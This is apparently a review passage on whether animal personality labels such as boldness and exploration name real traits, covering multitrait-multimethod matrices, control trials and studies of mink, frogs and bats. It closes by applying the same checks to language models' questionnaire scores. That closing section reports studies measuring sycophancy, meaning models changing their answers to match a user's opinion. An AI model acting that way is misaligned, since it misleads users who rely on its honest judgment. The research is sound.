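Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. An animal's score on an emergence test reflects its boldness, but also its walking speed and its reaction to being shut in a box. The variation in scores that comes from these other influences is called method variance. The same influences would also affect an exploration test that began in the same box, so the two scores could agree even if boldness and exploration were unrelated.

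A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations among tests of at least two traits, with at least two methods for each trait. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

- Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- They should correlate more with each other than with tests that share neither their trait nor their method.
- They should also correlate more with each other than with tests of other traits that use the same method.
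- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Meeting the first condition is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second condition, which they admitted may seem too obvious to state.

In 1937, Anderson measured hunger, thirst and sex drive in rats with two devices, an activity wheel and an obstruction box, in which a rat has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants. Hunger and thirst in the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated wheel tests of each drive did (0.83 and 0.92). But thirst in the wheel correlated less with thirst in the box (0.33) than with sex drive in the box (0.43). A researcher who had used only the wheel might have concluded that hunger and thirst were a single drive, when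 more probably the two scores correlated because some rats ran more than others.

High correlations with tests of other traits can also discredit a label. Campbell and Fiske rearranged Robert Thorndike's 1936 results from a test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The results gave no evidence that the test measured a separate social ability, so its name was probably a jangle fallacy.

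Campbell and Fiske found few complete matrices. Most researchers had measured one trait by two methods or several traits by one method, and most of the animal studies described so far have the same limitation. The sunfish and baboon studies compared two tests of boldness but didn't use two tests of any other trait. The study of nectar-feeding bats measured three supposed traits, all in one flight cage, so it couldn't separate the traits from the bats' general response to the cage.

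A complete matrix is most useful when two tests of one trait disagree. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations: both tests are poor, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. If one test measures something else, it may correlate with tests of that other trait, which is a clue to what the test should be called.

### Several tests for each trait

Carter and colleagues recommend a version of this for animals, which they call a multi-trait, multi-test approach. Psychologists can compare a person's own answers with ratings by friends, but biologists usually have to rely on watching behavior, so they vary the test instead. Agreement between two tests is less convincing when both are scored from the same kind of movement, because they share much of their method. Ratings by people who know the animals, like those of the baboons, are a more independent check,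 and Carter and colleagues suggest using them alongside experiments.

Under this scheme, a researcher chooses a main test and at least one other for each trait, and considers whether each test suits the species. Before collecting data, the researcher writes down which tests should correlate if the labels are right. The tests must then prove repeatable, relevant to the animal's natural life, and related to one another as predicted.

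Fixing the predictions in advance guards against chance results. Six tests give 15 pairs, and even if none of the tests were related, the chance of at least one significant correlation at the usual 5 percent level would be about 54 percent (treating the pairs as independent). A researcher who named the tests after seeing the results could find an explanation for whichever pair correlated.

### An invented example

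Suppose a researcher scores the same animals for boldness and exploration, both in an unfamiliar arena and in their home cages. These correlations are invented:

| | Boldness, arena (B1) | Exploration, arena (E1) | Boldness, home cage (B2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, arena (E1) | 0.45 | | |
| Boldness, home cage (B2) | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Exploration, home cage (E2) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two boldness scores converge, with a correlation of 0.50. This is the highest value in the table, though only slightly higher than the 0.45 between the two arena scores. The two exploration scores do not converge, since they correlate at 0.10 and so share only 1 percent of their variation. Anyone who treats them as interchangeable measures of exploration commits the jingle fallacy.

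The arena exploration score is closely related to boldness instead. Its correlation of 0.45 with arena boldness could be due to method variance, since an animal that froze in the arena would score low on both. But it also correlates at 0.40 with boldness in the home cage, and this correlation would be close to zero if the arena alone had produced the link. Arena "exploration" therefore seems to measure much the same thing as the two boldness tests. Reporting it as a separate trait is probably a jangle fallacy, so this one score is involved in both errors.

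In the table, scores for different traits correlate at 0.30 on average when they come from the same setting and at about 0.23 when they come from different settings, so sharing a setting adds roughly 0.07 to the correlation.

Alternatively, boldness and exploration could be two traits linked by a behavioral syndrome, and the home-cage test could be the faulty one, since an animal has little to explore in its own cage. Arena exploration would then have the right name. The researcher could check by adding a third exploration test, such as a maze that the animals can enter when they choose. If arena exploration correlated more with the maze than with the boldness tests, it should keep its name.

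The shared trait might be general activity rather than boldness, since an active animal could score high on both boldness tests and on arena exploration. Campbell and Fiske point out that a matrix can distinguish a trait only from the other traits in it, so this matrix would also need tests of activity.

The case against the exploration label depends on arena exploration correlating more strongly with home-cage boldness (0.40) than with home-cage exploration (0.10). A real study would need about 135 animals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, more than any of the boldness comparisons described earlier used.

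*Chiroptera Personality* (Schabacker and Knörnschild, 2026), a guide to measuring personality in bats, gives a simulated example in which the tests match their labels. The data cover 40 simulated bats, with two tests of boldness (how soon a bat left a refuge and how soon it fed again after a sign of a predator) and one of activity in a familiar place. The two boldness tests agreed, and how soon a bat left the refuge was unrelated to its activity. The example shows how to run the analysis but is not evidence about real bats. It is also not a full matrix, because it includes only one activity test. If that test were poor, it would be unrelated to boldness whether or not the two traits were separate.

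### Control trials

Control trials can help show what animals are reacting to in a test, which correlations between tests don't show. A control trial removes the feature that is supposed to matter and leaves everything else the same. Schabacker and colleagues used two in their study of bats. For the novel-object test, they hung an object in the bats' housing cages from the day of capture, then put the same object in the test cage in place of the new one. For the boldness test, in which bats fed under a bright light, they repeated the trial with the light off. They also gave the bats an extra night with the unlit feeder beforehand, so that the feeder would not be new.

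Both controls came out as the researchers had predicted (P = 0.003 for the object and P < 0.001 for the light), but the order of testing weakens the evidence from the object control. Schabacker and colleagues always ran it last, to make the object as familiar as possible. By then the bats had also spent more time in the test cage and may have lost interest in anything hanging there. Running the control at different points for different groups, after each group had spent long enough with the object in its housing cage, would separate this explanation from familiarity with the object.

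Both controls also compare averages, whereas a trait label concerns differences between individuals. Suppose one bat inspects a familiar object twice and a new one five times, while another inspects them 10 and 13 times. Novelty adds three inspections for each bat, so the control trial succeeds. But the second bat makes eight more inspections than the first with either object, so the difference between them isn't due to novelty. Researchers can check for this by measuring how closely the bats' scores in the two trials correlate, or they can use the difference between each bat's two scores as the measure. Similarly, Schabacker and Knörnschild suggest measuring boldness by how much longer an animal takes to emerge when there is a simulated predator.

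### Four tests of European mink

Haage, Maran and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of spatiotemporal conditions and personality on survival in reintroductions*, named traits by combining results from several tests. They used results from 80 captive European mink. Each had been tested with a rubber dog toy and a mirror in its home enclosure, and in an arena both when it was empty and when it contained a mirror. The mirror stood in for another mink. A principal component analysis reduced 21 measurements to three components, which the researchers called boldness, sociability and exploration.

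The boldness component drew on two tests, with loadings of 0.88 for approaching the toy and 0.64 for sniffing the mirror at home. A toy and a mirror are quite different, so these loadings support a shared trait better than several measurements from one test would. Haage and colleagues argue that naming a trait from several tests reduces the risk of a jingle fallacy.

However, the mink's response to a mirror depended on where they met it. Sniffing the mirror in the arena loaded 0.90 on sociability and only 0.12 on boldness. All ten measurements from the home enclosure had their highest loading on boldness, and none of the 11 from the arena did. "Boldness" may therefore partly be a mink's readiness to leave its nest and investigate things in its home enclosure. To separate the trait from the setting, researchers would need to test boldness in the arena and another trait at home, as in a full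 matrix.

A later check on the boldness test leaves the same question open. Haage and colleagues wanted to test young mink just before releasing them into the wild, but the animals had moved to new enclosures only days earlier, so a toy might not have stood out among everything else that was new. The researchers used a seated human instead. To check whether this measured the same trait, they gave the new test to 19 mink that had taken the original one, and the scores correlated at 0.60. With so few animals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Both tests also took place in the mink's enclosures, so their agreement doesn't show whether mink that are bold at home are also bold elsewhere.

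### What factor analysis and structural equation models add

The principal component analysis of the mink condensed their scores without assuming anything about what caused the correlations. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved properties, called latent variables or factors, influence the measurements. It separates the variation that the measurements share from the variation specific to each.

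In the invented matrix, for example, a single factor could influence arena boldness with a loading of 0.75, home-cage boldness with a loading of 0.67 and arena exploration with a loading of 0.60. Multiplying any two loadings gives the correlation that the factor would produce between those scores:

- arena boldness and home-cage boldness: 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50
- arena boldness and arena exploration: 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45
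- home-cage boldness and arena exploration: 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40

These match the table exactly, but three loadings can often be made to fit three correlations, so the match is weak evidence for the model. Adding the home-cage exploration score gives a stricter check. If that score's loading is 0.15, the model predicts correlations of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 with the other three scores. The table has 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, which is close enough that a small study couldn't reject the model.

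Structural equation modeling lets researchers specify in advance which latent variables influence which measurements, then compare that model with its rivals. A rival model of the invented data has separate factors for boldness and exploration. A rough least-squares fit gives a correlation of about 0.9 between the two factors, which suggests that they are nearly the same. But this estimate depends heavily on the weak correlation between the two exploration scores, so adding a third exploration test would help more than making the model more elaborate.

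In *Exploring links between personality traits and their social and non-social environments*, Peignier, Araya-Ajoy and colleagues (2022) used this method on wild poison frogs in French Guiana. They put each frog in a dark tube attached to a lighted box and opened a door between them. They expected a frog's boldness to show in whether and how quickly it left the tube, and its exploration to show in the distance it covered in the box, its number of jumps and the area it visited. The data came from 238 trials with 87 frogs.

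The best model had the two correlated latent variables that Peignier and colleagues had predicted. One test had therefore measured two traits, and combining all five measurements into a single score would have mixed those traits.

Overlap between the measurements within each group weakens this result. A frog that never left the tube automatically got the maximum time of 900 seconds, so the two boldness measurements had to agree for those frogs. A frog that jumps more will usually travel farther and visit more of the box. The two latent variables could partly reflect these overlaps. To show that they are traits, researchers would have to find the same two in another test. In addition, leaving the tube for a new box counts as boldness only under the wider definition.

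Peignier and colleagues also played the calls of an imaginary intruder to 51 male frogs and took four measurements of each male's response. They compared models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit to the data against complexity. The best model had a single latent variable, which they called "aggressiveness". But a model with two was only 1.7 points worse, less than the 2 points they required for a clear difference. In that model, one variable, "reactivity", influenced how soon a male turned and jumped. The other, "offensiveness", influenced how fast he approached and whether he jumped while the intruder was silent. The data therefore don't show whether "aggressiveness" names one trait or two.

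Structural equation models can also include a latent variable for each method, which would separate the mink's boldness from the effect of being at home. But Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's ideas often produces no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even with simulated data designed to suit it. Experts disagree on which alternative to use.

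Marsh and colleagues propose keeping Campbell and Fiske's conditions but applying them to correlations between latent variables. The researcher takes several measurements for each combination of trait and method to correct for measurement error, then tests each condition statistically. Marsh and colleagues demonstrated this with data from 18,047 school students. Few biologists will have samples that large, so many will have to use the original table and accept wide margins of error.

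Marsh and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't always treat differences between methods as a nuisance. Campbell and Fiske had made the same point, since one tester may study as a trait what another treats as an unwanted influence. If some mink are consistently bold at home but not elsewhere, that tendency could matter a great deal to a territorial animal. It would then deserve its own name, such as "boldness at home".

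### Who names the factor?

Researchers who use any of these methods still have to name the trait themselves. In 1995, the personality psychologist Jack Block objected to relying on factor analysis to decide which traits people have. A factor summarizes correlations among the measurements a researcher chose to include, and someone has to interpret it. Carter and colleagues recommend principal component analysis and structural equation models, but refer readers to Block's criticism. Schabacker and Knörnschild list labeling among the subjective decisions that can affect a principal component analysis, along with how many components to keep and how to rotate them.

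The real bats' three overlapping scores illustrate Block's point. The researchers based the scores' names on what they had put in the cage, not on the analysis. With better statistics, they could have measured the overlap more precisely, but they would still have had to choose the names.

Researchers can test a name by what it predicts outside the original tests, which is the best reply to Block. If the arena test in the invented example measures boldness, animals with high scores should approach a predator sooner. If it measures exploration, they should find food hidden in an unfamiliar place faster. An experiment with both tasks could support one name over the other.

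Haage and colleagues tested whether the traits they had measured in mink predicted survival. They released mink on one Estonian island in 2012 and another in 2013, and followed 25 of them by radio for up to 60 days. They predicted that boldness and exploration were more likely to affect survival than sociability, because European mink live alone for most of the year. Among the 19 animals whose fates they knew, bolder mink survived longer (P = 0.008), while sociability had no detectable effect. More exploratory mink tended to die sooner in 2012 and survive longer in 2013.

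This is good evidence that the boldness score matters outside the enclosure, but it gives little support to the name, because Haage and colleagues hadn't predicted whether bold mink would live longer or die sooner. Predators caused most of the deaths, so if boldness means taking risks, one might have expected the bold mink to die first, and that result would also have seemed to fit the name. The researchers who renamed baboons' reactions to a snake "anxiety" made a more useful prediction, that anxious baboons would watch a companion for longer, and it turned out to be wrong. Researchers could make a comparable prediction for mink, that those with high boldness scores will stay closer to a fox behind a fence, and test it away from the animals' home enclosures.

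## Should researchers keep the words boldness, neophobia and exploration?

Suppose a wild mouse takes about 40 seconds to touch a new plastic toy in every test. A researcher could publish that time as a measure of boldness, exploration or neophobia, or without a trait label. Biologists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing, which lead to different choices.

### Naming the trait after the situation

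Réale and colleagues would classify the score as a measure of exploration, because the toy is new. They compare such traits to body size. Biologists estimate a bird's size from its wing, leg or beak without claiming anything about its mind, and they could estimate a rodent's exploration the same way, from how far it moves and how often it rears up or sniffs.

Shared words also help ecologists find each other's work. Réale and colleagues searched 13 journals from 1989 to 2004 and found 877 papers with the keyword "aggression". Only seven of them also used "personality", "temperament" or "boldness", so anyone searching for personality research with those three words would have missed nearly all the aggression papers.

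The comparison with body size has a weakness. Large birds tend to have both long wings and long legs, so either measurement can be used to estimate the other. But chicks that were quick to eat a new food were no quicker to eat from a strange trough, although this scheme counts both reactions as exploration. Since Réale and colleagues don't assume that the traits in a category are correlated, the label "exploration" groups studies without implying that their scores are interchangeable.

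### Keeping a few labels for validated tests

Carter and colleagues suggest limiting the field to a few traits and the tests that have consistently proved valid for them. They would choose these using a meta-analysis that accounts for closely related species tending to behave alike. Under this proposal, researchers would have no agreed name for what the mouse's score measures until the novel-object test had been validated.

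Researchers have few validation studies to pool, and the results conflict. Tests agree strongly in gobies but not in sunfish, so averaging the two results would give a moderate figure that is wrong for both species. Carter and colleagues warn that a good test for one species may be a poor one for another. Researchers would probably need a separate list of tests for each group of similar species, which would make it harder to compare very different species.

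### Treating traits as dispositions

Kaiser and Müller, a philosopher and a biologist, argue in *What Is an Animal Personality?* (2021) that a personality trait is a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions. A glass is always breakable, but it breaks only when something hits it. Similarly, an animal's boldness shows only in a risky situation. They conclude that researchers should define boldness by a set of behaviors and the set-ups that bring them out, and then check that the behaviors correlate.

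Kaiser and Müller examined 30 papers on boldness in a range of species. Surprisingly many gave no reason for treating the behavior they measured as boldness. Others, including some from 2017 and 2018, relied on earlier studies or on common practice. The reason Kaiser and Müller reconstructed from the papers is that bold animals take risks when facing an actual or potential threat. Since an unfamiliar toy might be dangerous, Kaiser and Müller would call the mouse's score boldness if the mouse behaved consistently in other risky situations.

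This gives boldness a clearer meaning, but it doesn't make risk easier to separate from novelty, even though Kaiser and Müller exclude exploration that involves no risk. They also suggest that boldness may be testable only when the experimenter forces an animal into a situation. But elsewhere they count leaving a shelter as a sign of boldness, although animals usually do that by choice.

*Context Matters* (2015), a study of farmed American mink, proposes using "bold" and "shy" only for observed behavior and giving the underlying dispositions other names. It attributes the minks' reactions in nonsocial tests to two uncorrelated traits, fearfulness and coping style (an animal's typical way of responding to stress). Under this proposal, a mouse that quickly touches a toy has behaved boldly, whatever the reason.

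### Adding more traits

Koski (2014), in *Broader horizons for animal personality research*, objects that the five categories Réale and colleagues offered only as a working tool have become a blueprint. Researchers often measure a trait because others have measured it in another species. Koski would choose traits to suit the animal's way of life. For a baboon in a stable group, how readily it starts friendly contact may matter more than how it reacts to a toy. Before naming the mouse's score, Koski would want to know whether reactions to new objects matter to wild mice.

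A longer list of traits makes it harder to keep their names distinct. Koski points to "sociability", which researchers have used for cowbirds approaching another bird, lizards staying in a hiding place that smells of other lizards, and how often chimpanzees groom. One of Koski's own examples, "social skill" in water striders, may be a jangle fallacy, with two names for the same score. Researchers measured social skill in these insects, which live on the surface of water, through aggressiveness, because the most aggressive males failed to adjust their mating behavior to the individual they met.

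### Reporting only the behavior

Beekman and Jordan (2017), in *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights*, would drop the trait labels. They argue that "boldness" appeals to the public more than "average velocity" does, but velocity is what researchers can measure. They add that leaving a shelter early, covering a lot of ground and approaching an object may correlate only because all three depend on how fast the animal moves. Reporting speed as speed would prevent the jangle fallacy of giving the same thing different trait names.

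Plain descriptions can mislead too. Beckmann and Biro recorded how long damselfish took to leave shelter in an unfamiliar place and at home, and the two scores didn't correlate. "Time to leave shelter" describes both, so a description has to include the setting. It also has to include the starting distance, because taking forty seconds to reach a toy means something different for a mouse that starts beside it than for one that starts a meter away.

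The proposals would have these results for the mouse:

| Proposal | Name for the score | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Réale and colleagues | exploration | the mouse was reacting to something new |
| Carter and colleagues | boldness or exploration, after validation | how the mouse would probably do in other valid tests of that trait |
| Kaiser and Müller | boldness, if other tests agree | how the mouse tends to behave when there may be a threat |
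| *Context Matters* | bold or shy behavior | how readily the mouse approached, but not why |
| Koski | no standard name | if researchers name the trait, that it matters in the life of the species |
| Beekman and Jordan | time to touch a new object | how long the mouse took in that setting |

### Do researchers agree on more basic terms?

Better trait labels would not remove all the confusion, because researchers also disagree about the terms they use to define a trait. In *Terminology use in animal personality research*, Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä surveyed 430 researchers in early 2020 and reviewed 88 articles published from 2015 to 2019. They asked about "animal personality" and "repeatability", not about labels such as boldness.

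Of the researchers, 43.5 percent defined animal personality as differences between individuals that are consistent across time, contexts or both. No more than 17.7 percent chose any one of the other four definitions. When asked what personality means biologically, 46.7 percent chose differences in individuals' average behavior, while 38.6 percent thought it also meant that individuals have limited flexibility.

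They disagreed about repeatability as well:

| Repeatability reflects | Researchers | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| differences between individuals | 43.3% | 4.8% |
| variation within individuals | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| both | 21.6% | 70.2% |

The high figure for "both" among the articles depends partly on how Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues classified the common phrase "consistent individual differences", but they reached similar conclusions when they classified it differently. The participating researchers were volunteers recruited by email and social media, so they may not represent the whole field.

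Repeatability depends on the variance among individuals and the variance within them. It can rise from 0.4 to 0.5 either because the animals differ more from one another (the variance among individuals grows from 4 to 6 while the variance within them stays at 6) or because each animal is steadier (the variance within individuals falls from 6 to 4 while the variance among them stays at 4). A reader needs both variances to tell these cases apart, but only 30.7 percent of the articles reported them.

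Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues recommend stating whether a study concerns variation among individuals or within them. That would make the statistics clearer but wouldn't settle which trait label to use. A researcher could estimate precisely how much mice differ in the time they take to touch a toy and still not know whether the differences reflect boldness.

### Does the field need the idea of personality?

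Beekman and Jordan criticize animal personality research itself, which they regard as mostly a new name for questions that behavioral ecologists and geneticists were already studying. In one of their examples, the white-throated sparrow, males with a white crown stripe are aggressive and often seek extra mates, while males with a tan stripe do more to care for their young. The explanation lies in a cluster of linked genes and in how the birds pair up. Most white males have tan mates, who make up for the care that the males don't provide. Calling the white males bold and the tan males shy would explain nothing. *Animal personalities* (2017), a comment that sides with Beekman and Jordan, describes the concept in its subtitle as "an empty placeholder feigning understanding".

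In the reply *There is no special sauce*, Bell (2017) denies that "personality" implies any higher mental process. Researchers test the same animals more than once and measure how much they vary. Bell argues that the results raise the real puzzle of why natural selection has not removed inherited differences in behavior that affect survival or reproduction. But Bell agrees that researchers use "personality" loosely, as when a title announces that personality affects mating success though the study found only a link with boldness.

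Sih (2017), in *Insights for behavioral ecology from behavioral syndromes*, adds that following individuals through several tests led to new findings. For example, the link between boldness and aggressiveness is not always significant and depends on whether a population has a history of high predation.

Both replies make a better case for repeated testing than for keeping the words. Beekman and Jordan also welcome the improved statistics, and researchers could have studied the effect of predators on emergence times without using "boldness". A stronger reason to keep a trait label is that it can express a prediction about situations the animal has not yet faced, which a latency alone cannot.

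In *Dairy calves' personality traits predict social proximity* (2018), each trait predicted the kind of behavior its name suggests and not the other kind measured. Researchers scored calves for sociability, fearfulness and pessimism in their first two months, then observed them again at about four months. More sociable calves stayed closer to others in the home pen, but sociability was unrelated to how they reacted to being transported. Fearfulness and pessimism predicted distress during transport but not social behavior in the pen.

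Researchers have good reason to keep "boldness" and "exploration" for scores that pass a check like this in the species they are studying. Until a score passes, it is safer to name it after the behavior and its setting. "Neophobia" needs more care because it implies that an animal stays away out of fear of novelty. A researcher who uses it should name the kind of novelty, as in "object neophobia", and run a control trial.

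### A standard protocol for small mammals

Savazza, Merz and Mortelliti (2026), in *Measuring Personality in Wild Small Mammals*, concentrate on standardizing the tests and keep the usual five labels. They reviewed 133 papers on 54 species, published from 2000 to 2023, and found 14 different tests. About 86 percent of the studies used an open-field test or a variant of it, but these tests lasted from 30 seconds to four hours. Arenas for mice and voles ranged from 1,120 to 14,844 square centimeters and were larger on average than those for squirrels and chipmunks, which weigh five to ten times as much.

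Researchers had also interpreted the same behaviour differently, taking rearing up on the hind legs as a sign of exploration, activity, vigilance, stress or neophilia. Savazza and colleagues list the novel-object test as a measure of exploration in one table, but another table lists the interpretation of an animal's response to the object as "exploration or boldness". The mouse's 40 seconds could therefore be called exploration or boldness even within their review.

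They recommend five tests:

- the open-field test for exploration and activity;
- the emergence test and the handling test, which records how much an animal struggles when held, for boldness or docility;
- a mirror test and a meeting with another animal for sociability and aggressiveness.

For mice and voles, the open field should be a square or rectangular box of opaque plastic, with a floor of about 4,000 square centimeters. The test should last five minutes unless a pilot study supports another length. Researchers should clean the box with alcohol between animals, keep quiet and out of sight, and wait at least a month before repeating a test. They should include only repeatable behaviors in analyses of personality.

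The protocol would remove many accidental differences between studies, but Savazza and colleagues chose the tests largely because researchers use them often and in similar ways. They call the choice provisional and ask for more validation. A popular test can still measure the wrong trait, and standardizing it would spread that error to every laboratory. They suggest checking whether the mirror test agrees with real encounters, but they don't propose a similar check on the emergence and handling tests. That check matters just as much, because a mouse that leaves a tube quickly may not stay calm in the hand.

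The novel-object test is not among the five. Savazza and colleagues found that researchers had used objects as different as scented paper and glass items, often without showing that the animals found them new. They recommend comparing reactions to three objects: an artificial one such as a small plastic ball, a familiar one such as a local stone, and a natural one from outside the study area. If the mouse took 40 seconds to touch each one, novelty probably had little effect on its score.

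### Has practice changed since 2013?

Some researchers have changed how they name traits since Carter and colleagues' review appeared in print in 2013. *Context Matters* cites Carter and colleagues' warning. Haage and colleagues, Peignier and colleagues, and the calf researchers all used several measurements to form or check their trait labels. These examples show that researchers can apply the advice, but they don't show how many researchers do.

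The labels have changed little. *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* (2022) still lists Réale and colleagues' five categories as commonly studied traits, and Savazza and colleagues organize their protocol around those categories.

Many studies still lack basic checks. A quarter of the papers on small mammals did not measure repeatability, and the three that Savazza and colleagues cite as examples date from 2017, 2019 and 2023. In Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues' survey, 31 percent of those who had published on animal personality said they had used single measurements of behavior. Of the reviewed small-mammal articles, 59 percent appeared between 2019 and 2023, so old papers don't account for most of the variety in tests. None of these sources compares how often researchers validated their labels before and after 2013, so it is unclear whether careful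 studies are becoming more common or are still exceptions.

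## Does "agreeableness" name one trait in a language model?

Researchers also attach trait labels to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual test is a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. The model rates statements such as "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 to 5, and its average rating on a group of statements is its agreeableness score. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. People who score high on it tend to be cooperative, trusting and considerate.

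Biologists check whether a label names one trait by comparing how the same individuals rank on different tests that share the label. To do the same for language models, researchers first have to decide what counts as an individual.

### What replaces the individual animal?

One way to check whether two tests of agreeableness measure the same trait is to treat each model as an individual and see whether the models that score highest on one test also score highest on the other. The other way is to run both tests many times on a single model, under different prompts and settings, and see whether the two scores rise and fall together.

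Comparing different models can give the opposite result from comparing one model under different instructions. Suppose model A scores 4.5 for agreeableness and changes its answer to match the user's opinion in 10 percent of cases, while model B scores 3.5 and does so in 30 percent. The more agreeable model is less sycophantic. Suppose also that an instruction to be kind raises each model's agreeableness score by 0.3 and its rate of changed answers by 5 percentage points. Within each model, agreeableness and sycophancy then rise together. A developer choosing between the models needs the comparison across models, and a developer writing instructions for one of them needs the comparison within that model.

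The first resembles the among-individual correlation in animals, and the second the within-individual correlation. The parallel is loose. A prompt can tell a model to answer as a gentle nurse or a ruthless lawyer, and this changes its answers far more than missing a meal changes a fish's behavior. Some researchers therefore treat each character a model plays as a separate participant.

Models may also differ too little for the first comparison to work well. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in Big Five scores, which would correspond to a repeatability of 0.03. If the rest of the variation were random, averaging 100 runs per model would raise repeatability to about 0.76. But if much of the rest came from the wording of the prompt, repeating the same wording 100 times would give a stable score that might not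 hold for a different wording.

### Evidence for the label

The best evidence that these scores are valid comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression.

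A correlation requires scores that vary, so they varied the prompts. Each prompt contained one of 50 short self-descriptions (one mentions a job in an animal shelter), one of five ways to introduce the item and one of five ways to present the answer scale. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 response profiles for each model, which they analyzed much as a psychologist would analyze responses from 1,250 people. They presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

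Instruction-tuned models, which get extra training in following instructions, did far better than base models, which have learned only to continue text. Score reliability averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for the instruction-tuned, 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, but ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the base version. The table shows how closely the two questionnaires agreed, averaged over the five traits. The last column ignores signs and comes from subtracting the average gap that Serapio-García and colleagues report.

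| Model | Same trait, other questionnaire | Different trait, other questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.40 as evidence of discriminant validity. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o met that standard. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, although its scores on the two questionnaires agreed well. In the larger instruction-tuned models, profiles that scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression, as is also true of people.

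These are all correlations within one model. If the animal-shelter description leads to kinder answers on both questionnaires, the two scores will rise together, but this shows only that the model links the description to the same sort of answer each time. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is more or less agreeable than another model. The tests also share a method: each asks the model to rate statements.

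Serapio-García and colleagues recognized the second problem and added a writing task. They instructed four models to write social media posts as characters with set levels of each trait, from extremely low to extremely high, and rated the personality in the posts with separate software. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

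However, the same instruction set the trait level for both the questionnaire and the posts. If scores on each correlated with the instructed level at 0.8, they would correlate with each other at about 0.64 even if nothing else connected them. Nobody instructs human participants to be extremely agreeable before they write a post, so the human figure is not a fair comparison. The result shows that "agreeable" is a useful word for a style of writing that a prompt can produce, but it is much weaker evidence for a lasting trait.

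### Why do the questionnaires agree?

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suggest that a model can recognize which trait a typical questionnaire item is about and answer in the approved way. When the researchers rewrote items to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent.

They also compared questionnaire answers with replies to everyday requests. They used 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice seekers, each with five possible replies. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked some of these replies to particular traits. For each of eight models, Song and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to produce each reply, then ranked the five traits from strongest to weakest. This third kind of comparison is between traits within one model.

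Two Big Five questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77. Their average correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.26 and 0.11. A ranking of five traits is crude, and results for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but the gap between the averages was statistically significant. People's questionnaire profiles helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods are not entirely unrelated.

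If models tend to give the approved answer to every item, several supposedly separate traits could be one. *Personality Without Persons?* found this pattern in four of the Big Five, which correlated at 0.92 or more. In that sample, treating agreeableness and the other three as separate traits would be a jangle fallacy. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the traits separated more clearly in their best models, perhaps because their prompts supplied a range of characters.

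### Does an agreeable model give in to users?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaire scores predict behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models. Their tasks, adapted from psychology, measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model moral dilemmas with no correct answer. They then repeated each dilemma after a user's opinion that conflicted with the model's first answer, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

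About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, so the scores probably had some relation to behavior. But only 52 percent of the significant associations ran in the direction that Han and colleagues expected from research on people, close to the 50 percent that chance would give. Someone who read "agreeable" as psychologists use it for people would predict the wrong direction about half the time.

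Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat better. When Han and colleagues counted all associations, significant or not, 82 percent were in the same direction as in humans for the largest Qwen model and 68 percent for GPT-4o, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

The researchers also added an agreeable persona to the prompt, using lists of words associated with the trait. They then used regression to test how well the scores predicted whether the persona was present. For self-reported agreeableness the coefficient was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. For sycophancy the coefficient was 0.03 (p = 0.67), so the same rise multiplied the odds by 1.03. The persona changed how the models answered the questionnaire but had almost no effect on whether they gave in to the user.

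The coefficient for sycophancy varied from −0.05 to 0.32 across three wordings of the persona, and the highest value was statistically significant. Even that value multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, so the contrast with the questionnaire is still large.

It is less clear that agreeableness should predict sycophancy at all. To support the link in humans, Han and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Nettle and Liddle whose title concerns agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. A considerate person may understand a friend's view of a moral dilemma without adopting it. If agreeable people don't give in more often on such dilemmas, a model can hold its position and still fit the label "agreeable".

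### Asking about intentions instead of traits

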